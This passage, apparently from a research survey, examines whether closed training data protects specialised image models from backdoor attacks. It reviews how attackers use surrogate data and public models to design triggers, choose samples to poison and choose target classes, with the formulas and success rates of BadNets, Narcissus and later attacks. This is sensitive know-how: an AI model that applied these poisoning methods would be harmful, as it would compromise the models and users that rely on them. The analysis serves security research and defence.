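# Surrogate data in backdoor attacks on specialised AI models

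## Backdoor attacks and what the attacker is assumed to have

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model performs as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker picked in advance. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For a classifier, the attacker's chosen answer is called the target class. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by tampering with training data (data poisoning), although someone who controls the training code or the finished model can plant one directly.

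Models for narrow professional fields, such as reading scans or inspecting machine parts, learn from records that the public rarely sees. Many published backdoor attacks assume that the attacker already has data resembling the victim's. Whether keeping the records closed is enough to protect these models depends on what an attacker needs.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the simplest case, which is also the oldest of the well-known ones. A user outsources the training of a neural network to a malicious trainer, then tests the returned model on held-out images. In the first experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, the attacker copied a random share of the training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed the labels to a chosen digit and added the copies to the training set. Across all 90 pairings of true digit and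 target digit, at most 0.09% of the images with the lit pixel did not receive the attacker's label. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17%, so a user who checked only clean images would not have noticed the backdoor.

The same team then used 8,612 images of US road signs to train networks to react to a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. With each sticker, the networks classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the team put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network also classified it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

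A bomb and a flower have nothing to do with traffic, and the attack works anyway because of the false labels. An image of a 7 that carries the label 3 gives the network a contradiction that the shape of the digit cannot resolve. The lit pixel is the one thing the mislabelled images share, so relying on it is the easiest way to bring the training error down. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in the digit networks that appeared to do nothing except detect the trigger. Nothing in this mechanism requires the pixel to be related to digits, which means that an attacker can settle on it before seeing a single training image. (The team did check that the corner was always dark in clean images, so that the backdoor would not fire by accident.)

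BadNets requires data, because the malicious trainer makes the poisoned images from the training set they hold. Only the design of the trigger needs no related data.

### Definitions and formulas

Let $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$ be the clean training set, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$. Let $T(x,t)$ be the operation that puts trigger $t$ into input $x$, and let $k$ be the target class. The attacker picks some samples, with indices $S$, and turns them into the poisoning set:

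$$\mathcal{P} = \{(T(x_i,t),\,k) : i \in S\}$$

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, write the victim's training on the mixed data as

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} L\big(f(x;\Theta),y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(x',k)\in\mathcal{P}} L\big(f(x';\Theta),k\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\Theta$ its parameters and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Training thus pushes the model to be right on the clean data and to answer $k$ on the triggered data, both at once. Taken literally, the formula gives the two sets equal pull, however small the poisoning set, because each term is an average. A victim who does not know which samples are poisoned cannot weight them that way. In practice the victim pools everything into one set $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ and counts each sample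 once:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \frac{1}{|\tilde{\mathcal{D}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\tilde{\mathcal{D}}} L\big(f(x;\Theta),y\big)$$

The attacker may add the poisoned samples to the clean ones, as in BadNets, or replace the originals with them, as in the attacks studied in *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Two numbers describe an attack. The poisoning rate is $\rho = |\mathcal{P}|/N$, in the notation of a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

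$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x,t)) = k \;\big|\; y \neq k\big]$$

The survey's formula leaves out the condition $y \neq k$, so it makes attacks look slightly more successful than they are. With ten equally common classes, a model without a backdoor would score about 10% just by recognising the target class's own images.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Yang and colleagues poison 20 of the training images, a poisoning rate of 20/50,000, or 0.04%. To measure the ASR, an experimenter sets aside the 1,000 test images that belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the model assigns 8,640 of those to the target class, the ASR is 96%. Yang and colleagues report a similar average, 96.3%, over three image collections and two kinds of trigger, at poisoning rates between 0.04% and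 1%. Nine years earlier, Gu and colleagues had found it notable that a poisoning rate of 10% was enough.

The attack described so far is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned samples carry false labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels look correct to a human. Clean-label attacks matter because many outsiders can supply samples but can't control how the victim labels them. For example, a malware author can get a program into a malware detector's training set, but engineers or antivirus products decide whether to label it malicious. According to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), clean-label attacks make more realistic assumptions about the attacker but typically need more poisoned samples.

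Clean-label attacks cannot use false labels, which BadNets relies on to make the network learn the trigger. If a picture of a cat has a trigger but is still labelled "cat", the network can learn the cat and ignore the trigger. A clean-label attacker therefore has a motive to design a better trigger. The Narcissus attack does this by optimising its trigger beforehand on data resembling the victim's.

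### Four things that papers merge

"The attacker has data" can mean several things. Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier on chest X-rays and accepts some images from partner clinics.

| | What it is | Does it enter the victim's training set? | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted samples | The poisoning set itself | Yes | Forty altered X-rays that arrive through a clinic |
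| Surrogate data | Data related to the victim's task, for preparing the attack | No | A public X-ray collection on the attacker's own computer |
| Surrogate model | A stand-in for the victim's model, which the attacker trains or borrows | No | A classifier that the attacker trains on the public collection |
| Substitute data | Data unrelated to the task, in place of surrogate data | Usually not | Holiday photographs |

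Public out-of-distribution (POOD) data falls between the public X-rays and the holiday photographs. It is data of the same general kind, such as scans of a different part of the body, but it comes from another source and has different classes. It still counts as surrogate data.

One dataset can fill several of these roles, which makes them hard to tell apart. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) assumes an attacker who knows nothing of the victim's model or training schedule but has a feature extractor (a network that turns images into numerical descriptions) trained on the dataset under attack. The victim's data is therefore the raw material for the poisoned samples, the surrogate data and the source of the surrogate model. Yang and colleagues train no surrogate model and instead use a public encoder to choose which images to poison. They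 call their method "training-free", but it is far from data-free, because the attacker reads the entire clean training set.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the opposite combination. The attacker knows nothing about the face-recognition model or its training data, except for the samples the attacker injects. An attack that needs no surrogate data for preparation may still need *carriers*, meaning plausible samples to put the trigger on. For a face-recognition system, a carrier is a photograph of a face, which is free, but a plausible carrier for a model that reads a rare type of scan may be harder to get.

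### Reading and writing

Read access is the ability to see the victim's data or model, and write access is the ability to change them. Surrogate data makes up for missing read access, but it doesn't help an attacker who can't get samples into the training set.

NIST's taxonomy similarly separates an attacker's capabilities from their knowledge. The capabilities include control of the training data, model, test data and source code, as well as query access, which lets an attacker submit inputs and see the predictions. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker must place the trigger in the poisoning set and in the input that activates the backdoor. An attacker with only read access therefore cannot plant a backdoor by poisoning.

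Published attacks assume most combinations of read and write access to the data. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who both reads and alters a released dataset. Chen and colleagues assume one with only write access, perhaps through an insider on the data-collection team. Around 50 injected samples among some 600,000, fewer than one in ten thousand, were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

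*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) tested how much it helps to limit what an attacker can change when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. It used StingRay, an attack that poisons training data so that the model misclassifies one particular input. StingRay is related to backdoor attacks but uses no trigger, so the results apply to them only loosely. One target was a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. With full knowledge of that system, the attack succeeded in 63% of cases when the attacker could influence many of the relevant features, and in 5% when the attacker could influence few.

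### How researchers describe attacker knowledge

The standard scheme comes from a line of work on spam and malware filters, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, review. They describe what an attacker knows with four components,

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features the model uses, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the trained parameters. A hat over a component means that the attacker has only an approximation of it. What the attacker can change is a separate matter, which the scheme handles under "capability".

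In a perfect-knowledge (white-box) attack, the attacker knows the training data $\mathcal{D}$, the features $\mathcal{X}$, the learning algorithm $f$ and the parameters $w$. Researchers use this setting to study the worst case. In a limited-knowledge (grey-box) attack, the attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the parameters, and collects a surrogate dataset $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ from a similar source. Training on this dataset gives estimated parameters $\hat{w}$, so the attacker's knowledge is $\theta = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$. If the attacker can query the victim's model, they can use its outputs to label the surrogate data. An attacker who also does not know the algorithm uses a surrogate learner $\hat{f}$ in its place.

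Biggio and Roli call that last case LK-SL, for limited knowledge with surrogate learners, and their formula for it includes surrogate data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) uses the same label for an attacker who has the victim's real training data and lacks only the algorithm. The difference matters when asking whether closed records protect a model, because only the second attacker already has the real data.

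In the "zero knowledge" (black-box) setting, Biggio and Roli put a hat on all four components to show that the attacker has limited knowledge of each. For example, someone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) makes a similar assumption for backdoors, where a "minimal knowledge" attacker may have a general idea of what the model does and what type of data it was trained on. Keeping records closed does not remove this general knowledge, because a product's purpose is seldom secret.

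The scheme does not specify how good the approximation $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ must be, so $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ can denote either a large sample of the victim's own records or a loosely similar public collection. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes the ideal case, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model on a dataset drawn from the same underlying distribution as the victim's. Real surrogate data falls short of this by varying amounts. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) suggests sources such as intercepted network traffic and emails from elsewhere, and its experiments vary the amount of surrogate data.

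Suciu and colleagues draw finer distinctions with their FAIL model, which has four adjustable dimensions. *Features* are those the attacker can read, and *Algorithm* is the learning method the attacker uses to craft samples. *Instances* are the labelled training examples available to the attacker. *Leverage* is the set of features the attacker can modify, so the model also covers write access. For *Instances*, they ask whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known examples are enough to train a robust classifier. These questions bear directly on specialised models. They point out that a malware detector may rely on private or scarce examples, so an attacker may have to train a surrogate on independently collected samples.

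They also measured how much such ignorance lowers the success rate, again with StingRay. Against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew 35,000 of the 50,000 training images succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 70% for one who knew everything. Against an Android malware detector, the success rate fell further, from 50% with full knowledge to 27% with knowledge of a tenth of the training apps. An attacker with the same number of apps from the same distribution, but none that the victim had used, succeeded 21% of the time. The attackers also misjudged their chances. For the one who knew a tenth of the training apps, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on the surrogate model, compared with 27% on the victim's.

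Missing data barely reduced the attacker's success in one experiment and cut it by about half in the other. The experiments differ in too many ways (a neural network and a linear classifier, pixels and app permissions, 70% of the data and 10%) to tell which difference mattered. Writing about backdoors specifically, Li and colleagues call attacks "data-constrained" when the attacker cannot see the whole training set, and criticise earlier work for assuming full access.

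### The argument for closed data

With these distinctions in place, the case for restricted data as a protection can be put in three premises.

1. An effective backdoor needs data like the victim's.
2. In specialised domains, outsiders cannot get such data.
3. Closing the data off hurts the attacker more than the defender.

The conclusion is that restricted data protects specialised models.

Each premise is vague. "Effective", in the first, must mean achieving a certain ASR at a certain poisoning rate with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and "needs" could refer to designing the trigger, training a surrogate model or simply having carriers. BadNets shows that an attacker who controls the labels may not need such data to design the trigger, so the premise is most plausible for clean-label attacks. The second premise is about outsiders, whereas Chen and colleagues regard insiders as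 a main threat. It also matters whether "such data" means the victim's own records or anything sufficiently similar, because a hospital can restrict access to its own X-rays but not to anyone else's.

The third premise is a comparison, included because defenders also need data. Their clean reference data, the trusted samples used to test a model or dataset for backdoors, comes from the same closed sources. Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to a trusted clean set among the practical constraints on defence. Suciu and colleagues examine an older defence that rejects training samples if they lower a model's accuracy, and this defence needs a sizeable clean set to measure accuracy on.

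The argument relies on what Suciu and colleagues call secrecy (hiding information from the attacker) rather than hardening (limiting what the attacker can do). Security researchers have long distrusted secrecy, and *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) repeats the common view that security by obscurity is ineffective. Suciu and colleagues found a partial exception. When the attacker did not know all of the features that the malware detector used, the StingRay attack succeeded at most 12% of the time. However, that result concerns hidden features rather than the hidden records at issue here.

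Keeping training data secret limits who can read it, but planting a backdoor requires adding to the data or changing it. A hospital that closes its archive but accepts images from partner clinics still lets those clinics add data. The archive's secrecy can stop a dishonest clinic only if the clinic cannot prepare a working attack without seeing the archive or similar data, as the first two premises assert.

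## What surrogate data is used for

Before it sends in any images, a dishonest clinic that wants to plant a backdoor must choose a trigger, the images that will carry it, and the classes the backdoor will confuse. In BadNets, the attacker made these choices with almost no preparation, using a lit pixel, a random share of the images, and any pair of digits. Later attackers prepare with surrogate data, usually by training a surrogate model on it and measuring how the model responds. Surrogate data matters most for choosing the trigger in a clean-label attack, and much less when the attacker can falsify labels.

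### Why a clean-label trigger needs preparation

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much less often backdoor attacks succeed when the attacker keeps the true labels. They ran two dirty-label attacks, BadNets and Blend (which lays a faint pattern over the whole image), on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images among 50,000. With false labels, BadNets reached an ASR of 88.12% and Blend 77.99%. When the team put the same kinds of trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, and kept the true labels, the success rates fell to 2.60% and 1.40%, not far above the 0.44% for a model without a backdoor.

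Once the network has learned from thousands of clean photographs what a bird looks like, a triggered bird photograph labelled "bird" produces hardly any loss, so the network can ignore the trigger.

An attacker can overcome this by poisoning far more images. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, both triggers exceeded 90% ASR with true labels once the attacker had poisoned 70% of the target class, or 3,500 images. But the model's accuracy on ordinary images of that class also fell from 94% to around 85%, while it stayed above 89% for every other class. A victim who compared accuracy class by class would notice the gap, and few outsiders supply 70% of a class's training images.

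An attacker who wants to poison fewer images can make their natural features less useful to the network, or make the trigger more useful. Surrogate data can help with either.

### Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent

Zeng and colleagues compare their attack with three earlier clean-label designs, all of which start from an arbitrary trigger.

Label-Consistent weakens the natural features of each target-class image before adding the trigger, so that a network trained on the images relies more on the trigger. The attacker can use an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that pushes a classifier away from the right answer, or a generative network that blends the image part of the way towards a different class. A person still recognises an altered bird as a bird. Both methods need images from other classes. A classifier can be pushed away from "bird" only if it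 has been trained to recognise other classes, and a generative network can blend a bird into a frog only if it has been trained on frogs.

Hidden Trigger keeps the trigger out of the training data altogether. The attacker takes a target-class image $x$ and an image $x'$ from another class, puts the trigger on $x'$, and searches for a small change $\delta$ to $x$ that makes the two look alike to a feature extractor $g$:

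$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\,g(x+\delta)-g(T(x',t))\,\big\|$$

The altered image still looks like the target class to a person. A victim who trains on it teaches the model to place the triggered image in the target class too, because the two images have nearly the same features. In the original evaluation of Hidden Trigger, the attacker had a large advantage because the victim only fine-tuned a feature extractor that the attacker already knew. If the victim trains a model from scratch, the attacker needs clean data from all classes to build a comparable extractor.

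Sleeper Agent instead manipulates gradients, which determine how each training image changes the network's parameters. The attacker adjusts target-class images until their gradients point in the same direction as those of triggered images with false labels. To calculate these gradients, the attacker needs the victim's model, or several surrogate models trained on data from all classes.

Unlike Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent also link the trigger to one source class at a time, so a trigger prepared for frogs is not expected to work on trucks.

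All three suit an attacker who provides or can read the whole dataset. They are poorly suited to a partner clinic that contributes scans of a single disease, or to a user who uploads their own face to a recognition system and may not know who else is enrolled. If clean-label attacks always needed data from every class, closing an archive would make them substantially harder.

### The Narcissus objective

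Narcissus removes that requirement. The attacker has some samples from the target class and a general idea of the task. For example, they know that the victim is training a face-recognition model but not whose faces will be in the training data. They can therefore collect photos of other people's faces from the internet as POOD data.

The attacker trains a surrogate model $f_{\mathrm{sur}}$ on the POOD data and the target-class samples, then solves

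$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\sum_{(x,k)\in\mathcal{D}_k} L\big(f_{\mathrm{sur}}(x+\delta),\,k\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the attacker's set of target-class samples and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted triggers. The victim's own finished model would be ideal here, but it does not exist yet when the attacker designs the trigger, so the surrogate stands in for it.

Unusually, every image in the formula's sum already belongs to the target class. The attacker looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that, when added to any image of a bird, raises the surrogate model's confidence that the image shows a bird. The Narcissus trigger points towards the inside of the target class, away from all the boundaries. According to Zeng and colleagues, this direction depends mainly on where the target-class samples cluster, which the attacker can estimate without seeing the other classes. A conventional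 adversarial perturbation instead moves an image from one class into another, so its direction depends on where the boundary between the classes runs, and therefore on what the other classes contain.

It also changes what the victim's network learns. An arbitrary sticker on a correctly labelled bird does little to help the network classify the image, but a Narcissus trigger resembles the features that the network would use to recognise birds anyway. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the inward direction explains why their triggers still work on a different model. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but a high success rate on a different model does not by itself show that the triggers point inward.

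The attacker first trains the surrogate model on POOD data to teach it general visual features, then briefly fine-tunes it on the target-class samples to teach it what distinguishes that class. Training on both datasets at once gives similar results, but with the two-stage method, an attacker who changes targets only has to repeat the second stage.

### Narcissus on three image collections

For CIFAR-10, the target class was "bird" and the POOD data was Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small images in 200 classes. The two collections share no classes, though Tiny-ImageNet's "bullfrog" overlaps with CIFAR-10's "frog". The team poisoned 25 of the 5,000 bird images in the training set, which is 0.5% of the class and 0.05% of the whole set. The average ASR over three runs was 97.36%, meaning that the model classified about 8,760 of the 9,000 triggered test images from other classes as birds.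 Its accuracy on clean images was 95.20%, compared with 95.59% for a model trained on clean data.

The team also tried a surrogate model trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, and the ASR was still 85.88%. This model had been trained on none of the victim's classes, but the attacker still needed bird images because the formula above sums over them to shape the trigger. Fine-tuning the surrogate on birds for five rounds raised the ASR to 97.36%, but fifteen rounds gave only 83.80%, lower than with no fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an over-tuned model is already so confident in classifying birds that it provides little guidance in the search for a trigger.

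The team tried 20 combinations of fine-tuning and trigger-search length, with success rates from 70.63% to 97.36%, and adopted the best as the default. A real attacker could not run this comparison on the victim's model, so the headline figure for CIFAR-10 is somewhat optimistic for an attacker who has to guess the settings. Even the worst combination, though, had a far higher success rate than the earlier clean-label attacks.

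The table gives the 2022 preprint's success rates on all three collections. PubFig contains photographs of public figures, and the POOD data for it was CelebA, another collection of faces.

| | CIFAR-10 | PubFig | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 83 | 200 |
| POOD data | Tiny-ImageNet | CelebA | Caltech-256 |
| Poisoned images | 25 of 50,000 | 3 of 12,454 | 50 of 100,000 |
| **Clean-label attacks** | | | |
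| Narcissus | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |
| Label-Consistent | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Hidden Trigger | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Sleeper Agent | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| **Dirty-label attacks** | | | |
| BadNets | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blend | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |

The figures for Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent count only images from the one source class each attack was prepared for, which is an easier test. Hidden Trigger, Sleeper Agent and Label-Consistent also had access to data from every class, which Narcissus did not.

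On PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus even beat the attacks that used false labels, so a well-prepared trigger mattered more there than control of the labels. However, the comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage, because earlier papers mostly tested them at poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, at least a hundred times the rate used here. It shows that Narcissus works with very few poisoned samples, but not that the other attacks fail when the attacker has many.

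Three poisoned photographs were enough for the attack to work on PubFig. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger images, which leave more room for a trigger, and partly to the collection's uniformity. When every image is a face, it is easier to find a pattern that indicates one person without conflicting with anything else. If they are right, uniformity would also help an attacker against many specialised collections, since scans of one organ, for example, look much alike. The experiments used only everyday photographs and one target class per collection (birds, Miley Cyrus and bullfrogs).

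The success rates also depend on a stronger trigger at test time. In the poisoned training images, the trigger changes each colour value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. When attacking the finished model, the team tripled the trigger, to a limit of 48 steps. They argue that people inspect incoming test images less closely than training data, because a deployed system often has to respond at once. The older attacks were also allowed stronger triggers at test time, and went further, with limits of up to 255 steps for Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent. Fainter training triggers work less well, but with a limit of 2 steps, Narcissus still had an ASR of about 31% on CIFAR-10.

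In the version published at a security conference, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) also use target-class samples and POOD data, and report poisoning less than 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. The *reds-lab/Narcissus* page on Good First Issue, which reproduces the code description for that version, repeats the PubFig result of 99.89% with three images.

### Choosing which samples to poison

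Label-Consistent alters images to make their natural features harder for the network to learn. Some images are already hard to learn from without alteration. A bird photographed from an odd angle against a cluttered background gives the network few clear features to learn from, so a trigger helps the network more on that image than on a typical image of a bird.

The first methods for finding such images trained a surrogate model on the victim's entire labelled dataset, then selected images that the model kept forgetting during training or on which its loss stayed high. This requires as much read access as the older trigger designs. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) examined what an attacker can do with access only to the one class they supply. Their example is a plant species classifier for which a supplier in each region provides images of the plants that grow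 only there.

They first checked the premise with full access. They ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by how far a trained model's predictions were from the true label, and poisoned sets of increasing difficulty. The harder the images, the higher the ASR. Next they looked for a way to rank the images without the other classes. Their main method borrows a public pre-trained model as a feature extractor $g$ and measures how far apart two images are by the angle between their features:

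$$d(x_i,x_j)=1-\frac{g(x_i)^{\top}g(x_j)}{\|g(x_i)\|\,\|g(x_j)\|}$$

Each image's score is its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the target class. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are least like the rest of their class. These scores correlated only moderately (0.50) with the difficulty ranking based on full access, but they worked well for choosing which images to poison. A second method trains on out-of-distribution data, so it needs a surrogate dataset as well as the attacker's own class.

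In the preprint of the same work, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) report the following success rates for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images (10% of the target class) that all keep their true labels. The triggers are a BadNets patch, a Blend overlay and the faint wave pattern used by SIG.

| How the attacker chose the images | BadNets | Blend | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
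| At random | 45.01% | 37.55% | 60.54% |
| Public model, pre-trained without labels | 91.68% | 52.90% | 80.59% |
| Public model, pre-trained with labels | 92.14% | 60.86% | 85.42% |
| Out-of-distribution data, several classes | 81.27% | 56.89% | 80.76% |
| Out-of-distribution data, one class | 80.75% | 57.29% | 79.07% |

With the BadNets patch, 250 images chosen by the better public model gave a higher attack success rate (90.01%) than 1,000 random images (78.28%).

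A public model pre-trained with labels worked best for every trigger, so the most successful attacker collected no surrogate data beyond their own class. They used a model that someone else had trained on a large dataset and released. This weakens the case for keeping archives closed, at least where public models extract useful features. Public models are well suited to everyday photographs because they are usually trained on them. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method still helps considerably when the victim's images are very different from those the public model was trained on.

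Choosing samples is still less effective than designing the trigger. Narcissus needed 25 images to match the result of several hundred of the best-chosen BadNets images. The threat model is also generous in assuming that the attacker supplies the whole target class and can search all 5,000 images for unusual ones. A clinic that contributes a few dozen scans has far fewer to choose from.

Nguyen and colleagues present their results as a correction to Li and colleagues, who had studied an attacker restricted to certain classes. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the earlier team found such attacks impractical because they either rarely succeeded or were too easy to spot. With the same simple triggers and random selection, the preprint's results for Blend look much the same as the earlier team's, and changing the selection method is what changes them.

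### Choosing source and target classes

Attackers can also use a surrogate model to decide which classes to confuse. They average the model's internal features over all examples of a class to get a centre for it, then measure the straight-line distance between centres:

$$P_i=\frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x\in X_i} g(x),\qquad d_{ij}=\|P_i-P_j\|_2$$

where $X_i$ is the set of examples of class $i$. Two studies from 2026 use this measurement and draw opposite conclusions from it.

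*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack on semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as road, car or pedestrian in a driving scene. The attacker contributes part of the victim's training data and may change its pixel labels, so this is a dirty-label attack. The attacker also collects an auxiliary dataset of similar scenes that does not overlap with the victim's dataset, and trains a surrogate model on the auxiliary and contributed data together.

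The surrogate model guides a search over trigger properties (shape, size, position, number and intensity) and supplies the distances between classes. Zhang and colleagues pick pairs of classes that lie close together, on the reasoning that it takes less poisoning to make a model mislabel road as pavement than as sky. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, the resulting attacks had success rates between 91% and 98% across three networks. For instance, making ConvNeXt-T label cars as road worked 94.28% of the time. In the same team's tests, three older segmentation attacks with hand-chosen triggers reached 18%, 79% and 83%.

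It is doubtful how much the surrogate data contributed to this. When the team varied the trigger one property at a time, shape made little difference. A circle, a square, a triangle and a logo all scored between 92.8% and 93.7% at making cars look like people. Position and number mattered more for some goals. Moving the trigger off the car cut the car-to-road attack's score to 70.14%, and turning pavement into road worked 48.64% of the time with one trigger and 94.88% with ten. But an attacker without a surrogate model could guess that a trigger belongs on the object it should hide, and that a large surface needs several.

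The evidence for choosing similar source and target classes is also weak. With cars as the source class, the success rate ranged only from 90.58% (wall) to 94.28% (road) over eleven target classes, and even sky, which is dissimilar to cars, reached 92.50%. The source class made a far bigger difference. With road as the target, the attack worked on 94.28% of cars but 40.54% of riders and 1.43% of trains. Zhang and colleagues find that success rises with similarity, but they attribute the failure on trains to the rarity of trains in the data. Because trains are both rare and dissimilar to road, it is unclear from this result which of the two properties protected them.

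In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) choose the most distant target instead. Their attack uses one trigger with several target classes, and the target depends on what the image shows. With the trigger added, the model might classify a cat as a truck and a ship as a frog. This is harder to learn than a single target because the model has to recognise both the trigger and the original class. Earlier attackers assigned targets at random or shifted each class to the next one on the list.

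Wang and colleagues use the surrogate model to sort similar classes into groups, so that cats and dogs share a target and the model has fewer fine distinctions to make. They then assign a target $G(C)$ to each group $C$ so as to maximise the total distance:

$$\arg\max_{G}\;\sum_{C}\sum_{j\in C} d_{j,\,G(C)}$$

They argue that when the target class is close to the source class, the model is more likely to confuse the two classes' features, a form of feature entanglement, and that this interferes with learning the backdoor.

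On CIFAR-10 with five target classes and 100 poisoned images, the optimised assignment raised the ASR from 50.7% to 73.0%. With 500 poisoned images, the ASR reached 87.7%, and random assignment needed 2,500 to match it. Across poisoning rates and numbers of targets, the average gain was 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. Gains were largest with many classes and relatively few targets, reaching an average of 25.8 points on CIFAR-100 with ten targets. At the lowest poisoning rate on Tiny-ImageNet, neither method planted a working backdoor.

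These comparisons are cleaner than the segmentation ones, since the team changed only how classes were assigned and repeated each experiment five times. Neither study establishes a general rule about distance. They need not contradict each other, because an attacker who relabels patches of a street scene faces a different problem from one who wants a single trigger to produce several answers.

A more important limit for the question of closed data is that Wang and colleagues train the surrogate model on the victim's own dataset, so their attacker has full read access. Their results show how much an attacker can gain from good information about the classes, but an attacker who has only a similar dataset might gain less.

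### Transfer from the surrogate model to the victim's

Preparing an attack on a surrogate model is useful only if the results transfer, meaning that they still hold on a victim's model with a different design and training data. The evidence suggests that results can transfer between designs.

Zeng and colleagues tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with three network designs, using each as both surrogate and victim. All nine combinations had an ASR above 82%. Matching the victim's design was not an advantage. Against an EfficientNet-B0 victim, a surrogate of the same design reached 87.82%, while a ResNet-18 surrogate reached 99.97%. GoogLeNet was the best surrogate overall, at 99.5% or higher against every victim, and also the most accurate classifier of the three. They conclude that an attacker should focus on how good the surrogate model is rather than how closely it resembles the victim's.

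Choices of classes also carry over between models. Wang and colleagues changed the surrogate's design and training algorithm but not the victim's, and the ASR changed by at most 3.3 points. In the segmentation study, Zhang and colleagues compared three networks' rankings of class pairs by distance. Two rankings agreed almost perfectly and shared 19 of their 20 closest pairs. The third shared 13 of 20 with each of them. Keeping a model's design secret therefore seems to offer little protection against this kind of preparation.

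Training the surrogate on different data from the victim's is a harder test, and fewer experiments address it. Wang and colleagues trained their surrogate on the victim's dataset, and Zhang and colleagues used a portion of the victim's dataset plus similar scenes. Only the Narcissus surrogate trained solely on POOD data used none of the victim's data, and it too was trained on everyday photographs. The malware experiments by Suciu and colleagues give reason for caution, although their attack used no trigger. When the attacker had little of the training data, the attack succeeded far more often on the surrogate model than on the victim's.

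## How similar the data must be

In the experiments so far, the attacker's data ranged from the victim's own training set to a collection that shared none of its classes. Researchers describe nearly all of it as similar or related to the victim's data, but seldom say in what respect. The case for closed data has as its first premise that an effective backdoor needs data similar to the victim's, and whether that is true depends on which kind of similarity is meant.

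### Four meanings of "similar"

Two datasets can have the same classes, such as frogs. They can serve the same task, such as recognising traffic signs, even if the signs differ between countries. They can consist of the same type of input, such as colour photographs or English sentences. They can also lie close together in a model's feature space, meaning the model turns samples from both into similar numerical descriptions.

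An attacker can judge the classes, the task and the type of input from a description of the victim's product. Feature closeness is harder to judge because it depends on the model. Two images $x$ and $x'$ may have a small distance $\|g(x)-g(x')\|$ under one feature extractor $g$ and a large distance under another, and an attacker who has none of the victim's images cannot measure it. Yet feature closeness probably matters most for a trigger optimised on a surrogate model, since such a trigger can transfer only through features that the victim's model also uses.

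The four meanings can come apart even for datasets that most people would call the same kind of thing.

| | Cars from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet | X-rays of one organ from two scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Same classes? | Yes for cars, partly for the rest | Yes, if both hospitals record the same diagnoses |
| Same task? | Yes, naming the object | Yes, naming the disease |
| Same type of input? | Yes, though at 32×32 and 224×224 pixels | Yes |
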